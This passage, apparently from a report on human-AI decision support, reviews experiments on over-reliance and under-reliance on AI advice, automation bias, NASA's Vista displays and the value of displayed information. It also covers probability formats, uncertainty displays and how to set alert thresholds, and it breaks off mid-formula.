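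"Over-reliance" is also a loose term for two of the groups, because they never saw the prediction. Le and colleagues say they measured agreement for these groups. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell how often people would have made the model's mistakes anyway.

Hiding the prediction doesn't remove the model's influence either. The model gave the three prices equal priors, so anyone who adds up the weights can recover its prediction. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high.

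### When a recommendation would do better

Le and colleagues picked the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. Few people would use such a model. If it is right on a share $q$ of cases, the share of cases with a reliance error is

$$(1-q) \times \text{over-reliance} + q \times \text{under-reliance}$$

If the measured rates stayed the same, the recommendation would produce fewer errors once

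$$q > \frac{73.9 - 53.3}{(73.9 - 53.3) + (24.4 - 17.8)} \approx 0.76$$

The table shows the error rates below, at and above this point. The last column is for someone who always accepts the model's answer.

| Model is right | Prediction shown | Evidence for all prices | Always follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 39% | 50% |
| 76% | 31% | 31% | 24% |
| 90% | 23% | 27% | 10% |

With a model that is right 90% of the time, both groups would do worse than someone who simply followed it.

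The assumption that the rates stay the same is weak. People who used a 90% accurate model for a month would probably come to trust it more, which would raise over-reliance and lower under-reliance. The model's mistakes would change too. The model in the study was wrong about 3 of the 12 houses while showing little uncertainty, which should rarely happen with a better model. The 76% crossover is also imprecise. Participants differed enough that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 94%.

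The calculation also weights all errors equally. If following a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the crossover would rise to 90%. A hospital would need to estimate both harms before using such a figure to choose a display.

### Incomes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. One of the five groups, the evaluative group, had two buttons that opened the evidence for and against a high income.

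| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The model alone had a Brier score of 0.178. The differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), and the scores were noisy because each person made only four estimates. The evaluative group had the worst average, although Kornowicz had predicted it would have the best. All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people who had no help or only a recommendation.

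The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, but Kornowicz's evaluative group had to ask for it, and only 57 of its 91 members opened both sides every time. Le's participants also chose among three prices, so evidence about each one added something new. Kornowicz's participants had only two possible answers. Evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one, so an ordinary explanation of the model's answer already contains most of what an evaluative display would show. Kornowicz also offered a larger bonus per estimate and added text to the bar charts, because people in a pretest hadn't understood the charts. Those changes should have helped the evidence groups, so they don't explain the worse result.

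The most important difference between the studies may be the model's accuracy. Kornowicz gave each participant four individuals from a set of 20, and the model was right about 15 of the 20 (75%). At that accuracy, the rates from Le and colleagues imply almost the same error rate with a recommendation (31.8%) as with evidence for every option (31.6%). The tasks were so different that this is only suggestive, but the studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions do.

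Afterwards, participants described how they had made their estimates. In the group without AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 51 to 66% in the groups with AI. Kornowicz thinks this may mean that people left some of the thinking to the AI. This is weak evidence, because participants in those groups could also write about the AI.

### The same accuracy with different errors

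Two displays can lead to equally many errors of different kinds. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people can tell two cases apart from how much evidence they require before answering yes. If $H$ is the share of real cases they catch, $F$ is their share of false alarms, and $Z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

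A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means the person demands more evidence. The X-ray in the lung-cancer network catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of other patients, which gives a $d'$ of 2.12 and a $c$ of −0.22. A stricter reading of the same images might catch 80% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 10% of other patients, which would leave $d'$ at 2.12 but raise $c$ to +0.22. Which reading is better depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of an unnecessary scan.

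Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied this method to word puzzles. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same whatever help people had, but those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, versus 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation.

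The displays did change how much evidence people required. Compared with people who had no AI, $c$ was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. It was only 0.09 lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" and that expertise doesn't protect against it.

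The result doesn't clearly support that conclusion. Each of these changes has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap between −0.19 and −0.09 could be chance. A lower threshold also isn't necessarily worse. People without AI had a $c$ of about 1.16, far above the neutral value of zero, so they must have missed many themes that were there. The same shift would be more worrying in a forensic case, where a false match could harm an innocent person.

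### Adding evidence to a recommendation

These experiments give little sign that showing both a recommendation and the evidence combines the advantages of each. Kornowicz's participants did no better with both than with no help, and took 16 seconds longer per estimate. When people in the word puzzles had a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations, their threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with a recommendation alone. Once people have seen an answer, the evidence may come too late to change how they look at the case.

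Asking for the person's own judgement first avoids this, but it can make them rely on the AI too little. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already made a judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A system could also show a recommendation only when it is confident in it.

### Whether people open the evidence

People benefit from evidence only if they look at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept correct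 answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

Yet participants in that experiment clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Warren and colleagues suggest that the links may have helped mainly because the sources looked credible. They also report that Kim and colleagues had checked that the linked pages contained good, correct information. But the audits of real research agents found that many cited pages don't support the claims attached to them. A reader who judges those agents' links by appearance would gain less, and might trust a wrong answer more.

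Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants checked eight claims with the help of a language model, which gave a verdict, a certainty percentage and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. Two evidence documents were on the same screen and opened with a click. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

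In the groups that got written explanations, only 55 to 57% of people opened every document of evidence, compared with 83% of people who got no explanation. The explanations didn't noticeably change how often participants used the model's verdict. People used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Participants said they relied on the evidence for 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else.

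The explanations could also reveal mistakes. One cited a headline as evidence against the claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, then cited part of the same headline as evidence for it. A participant reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic". But if an explanation leaves out a passage that contradicts the verdict, readers can find that passage only by opening the document.

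In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the model more used the evidence less. The study can't show whether distrust led people to check the evidence or checking led them to distrust the model. It also can't show whether access to evidence reduced over-reliance, because every group had the documents. The researchers left out the names of the sources to avoid bias, and many participants complained. Some then judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, which are easy to invent.

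In an early trial of the task, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and participants concentrated on the documents and often ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. The share of people who open the evidence therefore depends partly on what they think they have been asked to do.

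### Professionals

Trained people also follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Those estimates were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

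The AI reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. However, for some genetic tests the main question is whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the professional moved to the AI's side of that threshold. This corrected 29 mistakes and created 38 new ones. The authors count those 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information.

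Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose the true percentage is 24, a pathologist first estimates 5, and the AI says 30. If the pathologist then changes the estimate to 27, the error shrinks from 19 points to 3, but the estimate is now on the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital that looked only at average error would miss this mistake.

The 7% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of harm. Estimating tumour cells by eye is unreliable, so some people's estimates would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without AI, and no group repeated the task unaided. But the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was on the right side of the threshold and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with misleading advice must have been higher. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be chance. Rosbach and colleagues found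 that more experienced professionals relied less on the AI. They cite an older meta-analysis of clinical decision aids in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Relying less on an AI isn't always better. In the study of tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 items. The table below gives the rates for those items, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

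| Share of wrong answers | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, when the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% |
| Tutors, when the AI was right | 25% | 21% |
| Other people, when the AI was wrong | 54% | 76% |
| Other people, when the AI was right | 22% | 13% |

Wrong AI answers misled the tutors less often than they misled the other participants, but the tutors also gained less from correct ones. Averaged over all the displays with AI, tutors judged about 72% of the items correctly, up from 70% without it, and the other participants about 76%, up from 71%. The AI alone was right 80% of the time. Adding a written explanation made people slower and didn't significantly change their accuracy, because it increased over-reliance while reducing under-reliance.

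Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise. The tutors, whose average age was 22, did no better than the other participants without AI, so their training seems to have made them rely less on the AI without making them better at this task. An expert who has relevant knowledge that the AI lacks should override it more often.

In both groups, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that found even less benefit. The AI outperformed unaided participants by up to 15.5 percentage points, but access to it didn't reliably improve people's results. To do better than the AI alone, a person using it has to recognise some of its errors without rejecting too many of its correct answers. On the tutors' task, someone who rejected one correct answer for each wrong one they fixed, and otherwise accepted the AI's answers,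 would only match the AI.

### What these studies can show

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions of good reliance. Ten experiments used the definition above, which compares only the machine's answer with the person's final answer. Another ten also recorded the person's answer before they saw the machine's. These experiments measured how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice and how often they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. The other two focused on whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the decision.

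The choice of definition can change the measured over-reliance considerably. Suppose an AI misreads 100 X-rays. A doctor working alone would have misread 50 of them in the same way, and the AI's advice leads the doctor to change 10 of the other 50 from right to wrong. Comparing final answers gives an over-reliance of 60%. Counting only the cases where the doctor started with the right answer gives 20%. The 20% is a better measure of the AI's influence, while the 60% shows how often the doctor fails to catch its errors. Researchers also use conflicting terms. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, some call it "correct AI reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance".

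In 20 of the 22 experiments, at least some participants recorded their own answer before they saw the machine's advice. Answering first is itself a way to reduce over-reliance, so the results may not hold for a doctor who opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top.

The choice of participants is a larger problem. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, and about a third used simulated AI systems. Interventions such as explanations or extra prompts to think sometimes improved reliance, sometimes worsened it and sometimes made no clear difference. Le and colleagues, Kornowicz, and Benk and Miller also tested lay people, although Miller proposed evaluative AI for experts who are accountable for their decisions. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence on whether evaluative AI helps doctors.

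Testing it on doctors would be expensive, particularly with an accurate system. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor has to judge 200 cases to see about ten errors. Experimenters can save time by including more errors, as Le and colleagues did, but doctors who notice them may stop trusting the system. If that happens, the measured rates no longer apply to the system a hospital would use.

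## Selecting and formatting information when time is short

A person who has to act within seconds can't read all the evidence, so a system has to choose what to show first and what to leave out. The format also affects how much people take in. Engineers worked on this problem in the early 1990s at NASA's Mission Control in Houston, where flight controllers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines.

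### The Vista project

The Shuttle had two large engines for changing its orbit and three banks of smaller thrusters. If something went wrong while a large engine was firing, a controller could let the burn continue, stop it, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) explains that stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. The controllers' main screen was crowded with readings from all five systems. To see trends, they had to call up another screen, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, 1993) describes as a large table of numbers.

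The Vista project began in 1991 and built belief networks that estimated the probability of each fault from the sensor readings. The networks also had nodes for sensor failure. Suppose a helium leak has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a gauge has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking at a low reading (both numbers are invented). If the tank has one gauge and it reads low, a stuck gauge is ten times as probable as a leak. If it has two independent gauges and both read low, a leak is ten times as probable as two stuck gauges. Experienced controllers also knew that some broken sensors produce a smooth wave, and others show a quantity rising when physics allows it only to fall.

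The first prototype gave each of the five systems a panel in a fixed part of the screen, so controllers always knew where to look. When the network calculated that an engine was probably in trouble, that engine's panel expanded to show more detail, and the panels for healthy systems shrank to summaries. The prototype listed the possible faults twice, once by probability and once by urgency, which was the probability multiplied by the loss that delay would cause. A fault with a 5% probability and a loss of 20 would rank below a fault with a 60% probability and a loss of 1 in the first list, but above it in the second.

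The second version, Vista-II, also ranked four actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A controller could continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. In *Vista Goes Online*, Barry, Horvitz and colleagues report that the prior probabilities and utilities came from surveys of all the controllers responsible for these burns. The utilities captured the "gut feeling" of experienced controllers. The ranking could therefore pass on experience to a trainee, but it was a weak independent check on the controllers who supplied the numbers.

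Vista-II went into service in 1993, but there is little published evidence that it helped. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues write that the propulsion team reviewed the prototype with enthusiasm. Barry and colleagues mention "rigorous tests" in which the numbers worked extremely well, but give no results. Horvitz and Barry report enthusiasm from experts and trainees. None of the three papers reports how often the networks identified the right fault, or whether controllers decided faster or better with Vista than with the old screens.

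### What a hidden item is worth

Vista's early rules for expanding panels came from the designers' judgement. Horvitz and Barry wanted a principle that would say when an item deserves space on the screen, and proposed the *expected value of revealed information*:

$$\text{EVRI}(e) = \text{EU}[A^*(E + e)] - \text{EU}[A^*(E)]$$

Here $E$ is the evidence on the screen and $e$ is the hidden item. $A^*$ is the best action for someone who knows only the evidence in brackets. EU is that action's expected utility, which the system calculates from everything it knows, including evidence it hasn't shown. If revealing the item wouldn't change the action, the item's value is zero.

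Suppose a patient in the lung-cancer network has a positive X-ray and isn't breathless, and nobody knows whether the patient smokes. The doctor can order a biopsy or wait. We assign invented losses of 1 to a needless biopsy and 20 to a missed cancer, and no loss to a correct decision. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, the expected loss is $1 - p$ for a biopsy and $20p$ for waiting. The two are equal at $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%.

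| On the screen | Probability of cancer | Expected cost of biopsy | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 5.0% | 0.950 | 1.006 | Biopsy |
| Positive X-ray, not breathless | 2.6% | 0.974 | 0.516 | Wait |

A doctor who sees only the X-ray will order a biopsy. The system also has data showing that the patient isn't breathless, so it calculates an expected loss of 0.974 for the biopsy and 0.516 for waiting. Telling the doctor that the patient isn't breathless would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.974 − 0.516 ≈ 0.46, nearly half the loss from a needless biopsy.

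This differs from the ordinary value of information, which applies when nobody has the answer yet. If the doctor still had to ask about breathlessness, there would be a 68% chance that the answer is no, which would save 0.46, and a 32% chance that it is yes, which would leave the plan unchanged. The question would be worth 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. A display system already has the answer, so it doesn't need to average over the possibilities.

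The next version subtracts the cost of reading. If $t(E)$ is the time a person needs to review the evidence $E$, the net value is

$$\text{NEVRI}(e) = \text{EU}[A^*(E + e),\, t(E + e)] - \text{EU}[A^*(E),\, t(E)]$$

If the delay from reading about breathlessness reduced the benefit by 0.1, showing that information would still have a net benefit of 0.36. If the delay reduced the benefit by 0.5, showing it would do slightly more harm than good. A long enough delay can also change which action is best. For example, a controller may read about a failing engine until it is too late to save the engine.

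Both formulas assume that the person chooses as well as the system would from the same evidence. The third version, the *expected value of displayed information*, replaces the best action with a forecast of what this particular person will do:

$$\text{EVDI}(e) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid E + e)\,\text{EU}[A_i, t(E + e)] - \sum_i P(A_i \mid E)\,\text{EU}[A_i, t(E)]$$

Suppose a trainee who sees only the X-ray orders a biopsy 90% of the time, and one who also reads that the patient isn't breathless orders it 60% of the time. Ignoring delay, showing trainees this information is worth only 0.30 × 0.46 ≈ 0.14. If the delay from reading it subtracted 0.2, the system would show it to an expert but hide it from a trainee. That may be right in an emergency, but it would teach trainees poorly, because they would never see the evidence they need to learn to use.

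The forecasts require a model of the trainee. Horvitz and Barry asked expert trainers to take the full belief network, delete the distinctions and arrows that a trainee wouldn't know about, and reassess the probabilities. The trainers were comfortable doing this, but predicting actions from beliefs was harder, because people don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. Horvitz and Barry preferred the simpler EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and considered the third version more useful for training.

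Checking items one at a time is quick but can give the wrong answer. For the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, smoking alone gives a 3.2% probability of cancer and breathlessness alone gives 2.5%. Adding either one to a blank screen would not change the decision to wait, so each has a value of zero. Together they give 6.7%, which is high enough to justify a biopsy, so the pair has a value of 4.1. An item can also have a negative value. For a breathless non-smoker with a positive X-ray, the probability given all the evidence is 2.8%, so waiting is better. Someone who saw only the X-ray would order a biopsy, and would have done better with a blank screen. Testing every combination avoids both errors, but the number of combinations doubles with each item, so Horvitz and Barry suggest testing groups of related readings instead.

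### Hiding the evidence of an error

These calculations treat the system's own model as correct, so an item that would reveal a mistake in the model may get a value of zero. A display that follows the formula will then leave the item out.

One strategy that Horvitz and Barry propose is to look for the smallest set of evidence that leads to the action the system ranks best. For the patient with a positive X-ray and no breathlessness, that action is to wait. But waiting is also the best action when nothing is known about the patient, since the prior is only 1.16%. The smallest set is therefore empty, and the doctor would not see the positive X-ray.

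Suppose the clinic has a new X-ray machine with a false-positive rate of 5%, and nobody has updated the 20% in the network. The correct probability for this patient is 9.6%, and the doctor should order a biopsy. A doctor who knew about the new machine could catch the mistake if the screen showed the X-ray result, but the screen is blank, so the doctor has no reason to look for a mistake.

Vista-II had a feature with a similar risk. Once the probability of a fault passed a level that the controller could adjust, the program could stop updating its probabilities and its ranking of actions. Barry and colleagues had a sensible reason for this. Some faults look convincing at first but later resemble a different fault, so the first diagnosis is the best one. But if the first diagnosis is wrong, contradictory readings that arrive after the freeze don't change the probabilities on the screen.

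Horvitz and Barry knew that the models could be incomplete or inaccurate. They wanted future systems to estimate how reliable their own conclusions were and to recognise when a person was likely to know better. As an immediate safeguard, they let controllers open any display from a menu or a small map of the panels, whatever the program had chosen to show.

Manual access prevents the system from withholding anything permanently, but a person has to suspect a problem before looking for it. An emergency leaves little time to look, and even people with plenty of time often don't, as the low rate of clicks on the chatbot Theta's sources showed. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for predicting how cancer patients will respond to treatment. It included a gallery of the most similar earlier patients, which could help a doctor judge whether a prediction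 made sense. The people who helped build the tool loved the gallery, but the wider group of users "neither used it nor saw its value". In the same project, clinicians trusted predictions that the team knew to be wrong.

Highlighting the important data is safer than hiding the rest. Horvitz and Barry suggest keeping all the data on the screen and colouring each item according to its value, as their prototype of Vista-III did, although this makes the screen more crowded. If something has to be left out, a short line could give the strongest omitted evidence on each side, in decibans. For the patient above, it would read "not shown: one item at +6.5, one at −3.0". The doctor would then know that the file contains substantial evidence for cancer, even though it didn't change the recommendation. No one seems to have tested such a line.

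### Counts and percentages

The wording of an item on the screen affects whether people understand it. The best-studied choice is between percentages and *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people from a single group. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, compare the two with a problem about breast-cancer screening. In the natural-frequency version, 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the other 990. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 8/(8 + 95), or about 8%. Someone given the percentages (1%, 80% and 9.6%) has to multiply the 80% and the 9.6% by the sizes of the groups they apply to before comparing them.

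Counts are natural frequencies only if they all come from one group. "90 out of 100 people with cancer, and 20 out of 100 people without it, have a positive X-ray" uses two groups and leaves out how rare cancer is, so the calculation is as hard as with percentages.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems like this in different wordings. They accepted an answer only if it was correct to the nearest percentage point or so and the student's written working showed a valid method. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) credits these experiments with showing that counts substantially increase accuracy. In a later experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians given counts got 46% of the answers right.

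McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed the benefit. The table gives their averages, as Fenwick and colleagues report them, along with results from three other studies: *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021).

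| Who answered | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students, simple and complex tasks | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Medical students (Binder and colleagues), text | 6% | 42% |
| Medical students (Binder and colleagues), tree diagram | 22% | 60% |

The complex tasks in the second row involved two or three pieces of evidence, as a belief network usually does. Using counts still raised the share of correct answers on these tasks by about 30 percentage points.

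Most people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong even with counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many people convert the counts back into percentages and then get stuck. Fenwick and colleagues point to evidence that training helps with both formats and that mathematically trained people can do well with percentages. Readers may also fail to notice which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly with percentages and almost 30% did with counts, but people rated the two formats as equally useful.

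Counts may also save time, though less than the most striking figures suggest. Binder and colleagues report that the median time for a correct answer was 9 minutes 59 seconds with percentages in text, but 2 minutes 55 seconds with a tree diagram of counts. Only about seven of the 111 students solved the percentage version, so the first median is based on very few people. Across all answers, right or wrong, the median was 4 minutes 36 seconds for text with either percentages or counts, 2 minutes 56 seconds for a tree of counts, and 5 minutes for a tree of percentages. Counts therefore saved time only when shown in a tree, although counts in text did make people more accurate. However, the students had no time limit.

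Participants in these experiments have to calculate a posterior themselves, whereas a belief network calculates it for its users. Counts should mainly help those users see why the answer is so low and check it. The display for the patient above could read: "Of 10,000 patients, about 1,421 have a positive X-ray and aren't breathless. About 37 of them have cancer." It should add that a program calculated these numbers from the network's tables, because readers may otherwise think someone followed 10,000 real patients.

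### Words such as "unlikely"

A language model that explains a network's result may write "cancer is very unlikely" instead of "2.6%". Words are quick to read but imprecise. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of the probabilities people attach to such expressions.

| Expression | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
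| Somewhat unlikely | 31% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

Given the figures above, the doctor should order a biopsy at any probability over 4.8%. Both 5.0% and 2.6% could be called "very unlikely", so the doctor can't tell from the phrase whether the patient is above that threshold. A doctor who took it to mean 12% would order the biopsy in both cases. Words are especially poor at separating small probabilities, and small probabilities matter most when a mistake would be very harmful.

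People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took an expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. When events were equally common, they took it to mean a higher probability if the consequences were more severe. Lung cancer is both rare and severe, so these effects oppose each other, and nobody can predict how a patient will understand "unlikely".

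Language models add another source of error when they put probabilities into words. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), they rank expressions such as "unlikely" in much the same order as people do but often attach different probabilities to them. A model could therefore receive the correct number from a network and describe it with a word that suggests a different number to the reader. Printing the number next to the word, as in "very unlikely (2.6%)", avoids this.

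### Digits and shapes under time pressure

Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, tested how time pressure affects people's use of different display formats. Twenty students learned to identify which of four states a system was in from four readings. Half saw the readings as digits and half as a polygon whose shape depended on the readings. After training, each student had to answer within their own average time, then within half and a quarter of it, in varying order.

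| Time allowed | Digits | Polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
| Own average time | 90% | 81% |
| Half | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter | 58% | 73% |

The students who read digits had been slower in training, so their time limits were longer. At similar limits, digits were better as long as people had time to read them. With about 1.8 seconds, accuracy was 88% for digits and 81% for the polygon. With about 0.9 seconds, it was 58% for digits and 80% for the polygon. Every condition also allowed about half a second of extra time to respond.

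People using the polygon made most of their errors when the readings were close to the boundary between two states, while people using the digits did about equally well on clear and unclear cases until time became very short. An emergency is often both urgent and unclear, so neither format is safe by itself. Coury and Boulette recommend showing both, although this experiment didn't test the combination. The experiment also used students who classified artificial readings in a second or two, which is very different from a doctor reading a file for five minutes.

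*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends compact, precise displays when a situation is simple and certain, and more context when it is complex and uncertain. Vista's expanding panels fit this advice. But delay is harmful in a crisis, so people have the least time to read context when they most need it.

### Showing how sure the AI is

Many designers hope that people will check an AI's answer more carefully if it comes with a measure of uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, another saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded red. The last group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim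 and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Everyone could open the answer's links or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Correct answers | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| Each argument | 65% | 67% | 32% | 25% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, whereas a warning should lower it. The shading showed how improbable each word was as the next word of the text. A word can be improbable because it has several good synonyms, even if the fact it expresses is certain.

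The diagram of arguments looks most like a belief network, and people who saw it checked outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But these people were only about as accurate as those who were shown no uncertainty. The same language model that wrote the answer also produced the scores in the diagram, so reading them was no substitute for checking a source. The three displays differed in both appearance and detail, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

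Showing uncertainty can also lower people's confidence without changing how well they do the task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned nurses' shifts felt less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did, so a designer who judged the display by users' confidence could reject it for the wrong reason.

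An uncertainty score can help people find errors only if it tends to be higher when the AI is wrong. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) presents a theoretical model which predicts that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. Language models are often too confident in their wrong answers, which may be one reason the scores in the medical experiment didn't help.

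## Deciding when to alert a person

Unlike a display, an alert interrupts people who are doing something else. The alert threshold, the probability above which a system interrupts a person, should depend on both the harm of interrupting them and the harm of not alerting them about a patient who turns out to be ill.

### Deriving the threshold

The choice between a biopsy and waiting came down to comparing expected costs, and the same comparison works for alerts. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, an alert is cheaper than silence when $(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M$, or

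$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the biopsy example, the threshold is again 4.8%. A positive X-ray puts the average patient at 5.0%, just enough to trigger an alert.

That margin is small. If the X-ray's false-positive rate were 22% instead of 20%, the probability would fall to 4.6% and an X-ray alone would never trigger an alert. The same would happen if a miss were 18 times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold would rise to 5.3%. Nobody knows either number that precisely, so a clinic should try several values before it chooses a threshold.

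The harm assigned to a miss should also be limited to what the alert can prevent. If doctors would find half of these cancers in time without any alert, the average harm from not alerting falls to 10 per patient with cancer, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same formula for analysts who review warnings of attacks on computer networks. They treat a missed attack as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which again gives a threshold of 9.1%, and report that this reduced total losses by orders of magnitude. But the analysts were simulated, and in the comparison conditions they escalated a warning only when the probability of an attack reached 50% or 70%, so most of the gain probably comes from the lower threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a safety rule that escalates uncertain cases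 even below the threshold. They define uncertain cases as those between 45% and 55%, which are all above 9.1%, so the rule never changes a decision.

### How many false alarms the threshold allows

Using a threshold of 4.8% means accepting up to 20 false alarms for each true one. The table shows what this means for 10,000 patients. The last column adds 20 points for each cancer caught and subtracts 1 for each false alarm.

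| Alert when | True alarms | False alarms | False per true | Cancers caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray is positive | 105 | 1,977 | 19 | 90% | About 120 |
| X-ray is positive and patient is breathless | 68 | 593 | 9 | 58.5% | About 770 |

Requiring breathlessness as well cuts false alarms by 70% but misses another 37 cancers. This rule is still much better, given the relative weights assigned to false alarms and missed cancers. Applying the 4.8% threshold after breathlessness has been recorded leads to the same rule, because the probability of cancer is 10.3% for breathless patients and 2.6% for the others. A system that alerts as soon as the X-ray arrives, before anyone has asked about breathlessness, loses most of the benefit.

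A system can safely wait for more evidence only if that evidence will arrive before the delay causes harm. A day's delay matters little for a slow-growing tumour, but for an infection that can kill within hours, the system may have to alert someone on less evidence and accept more false alarms.

### From a percentage to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often the system checks:

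$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \text{checks per hour} \times \text{false-alarm rate per check}$$

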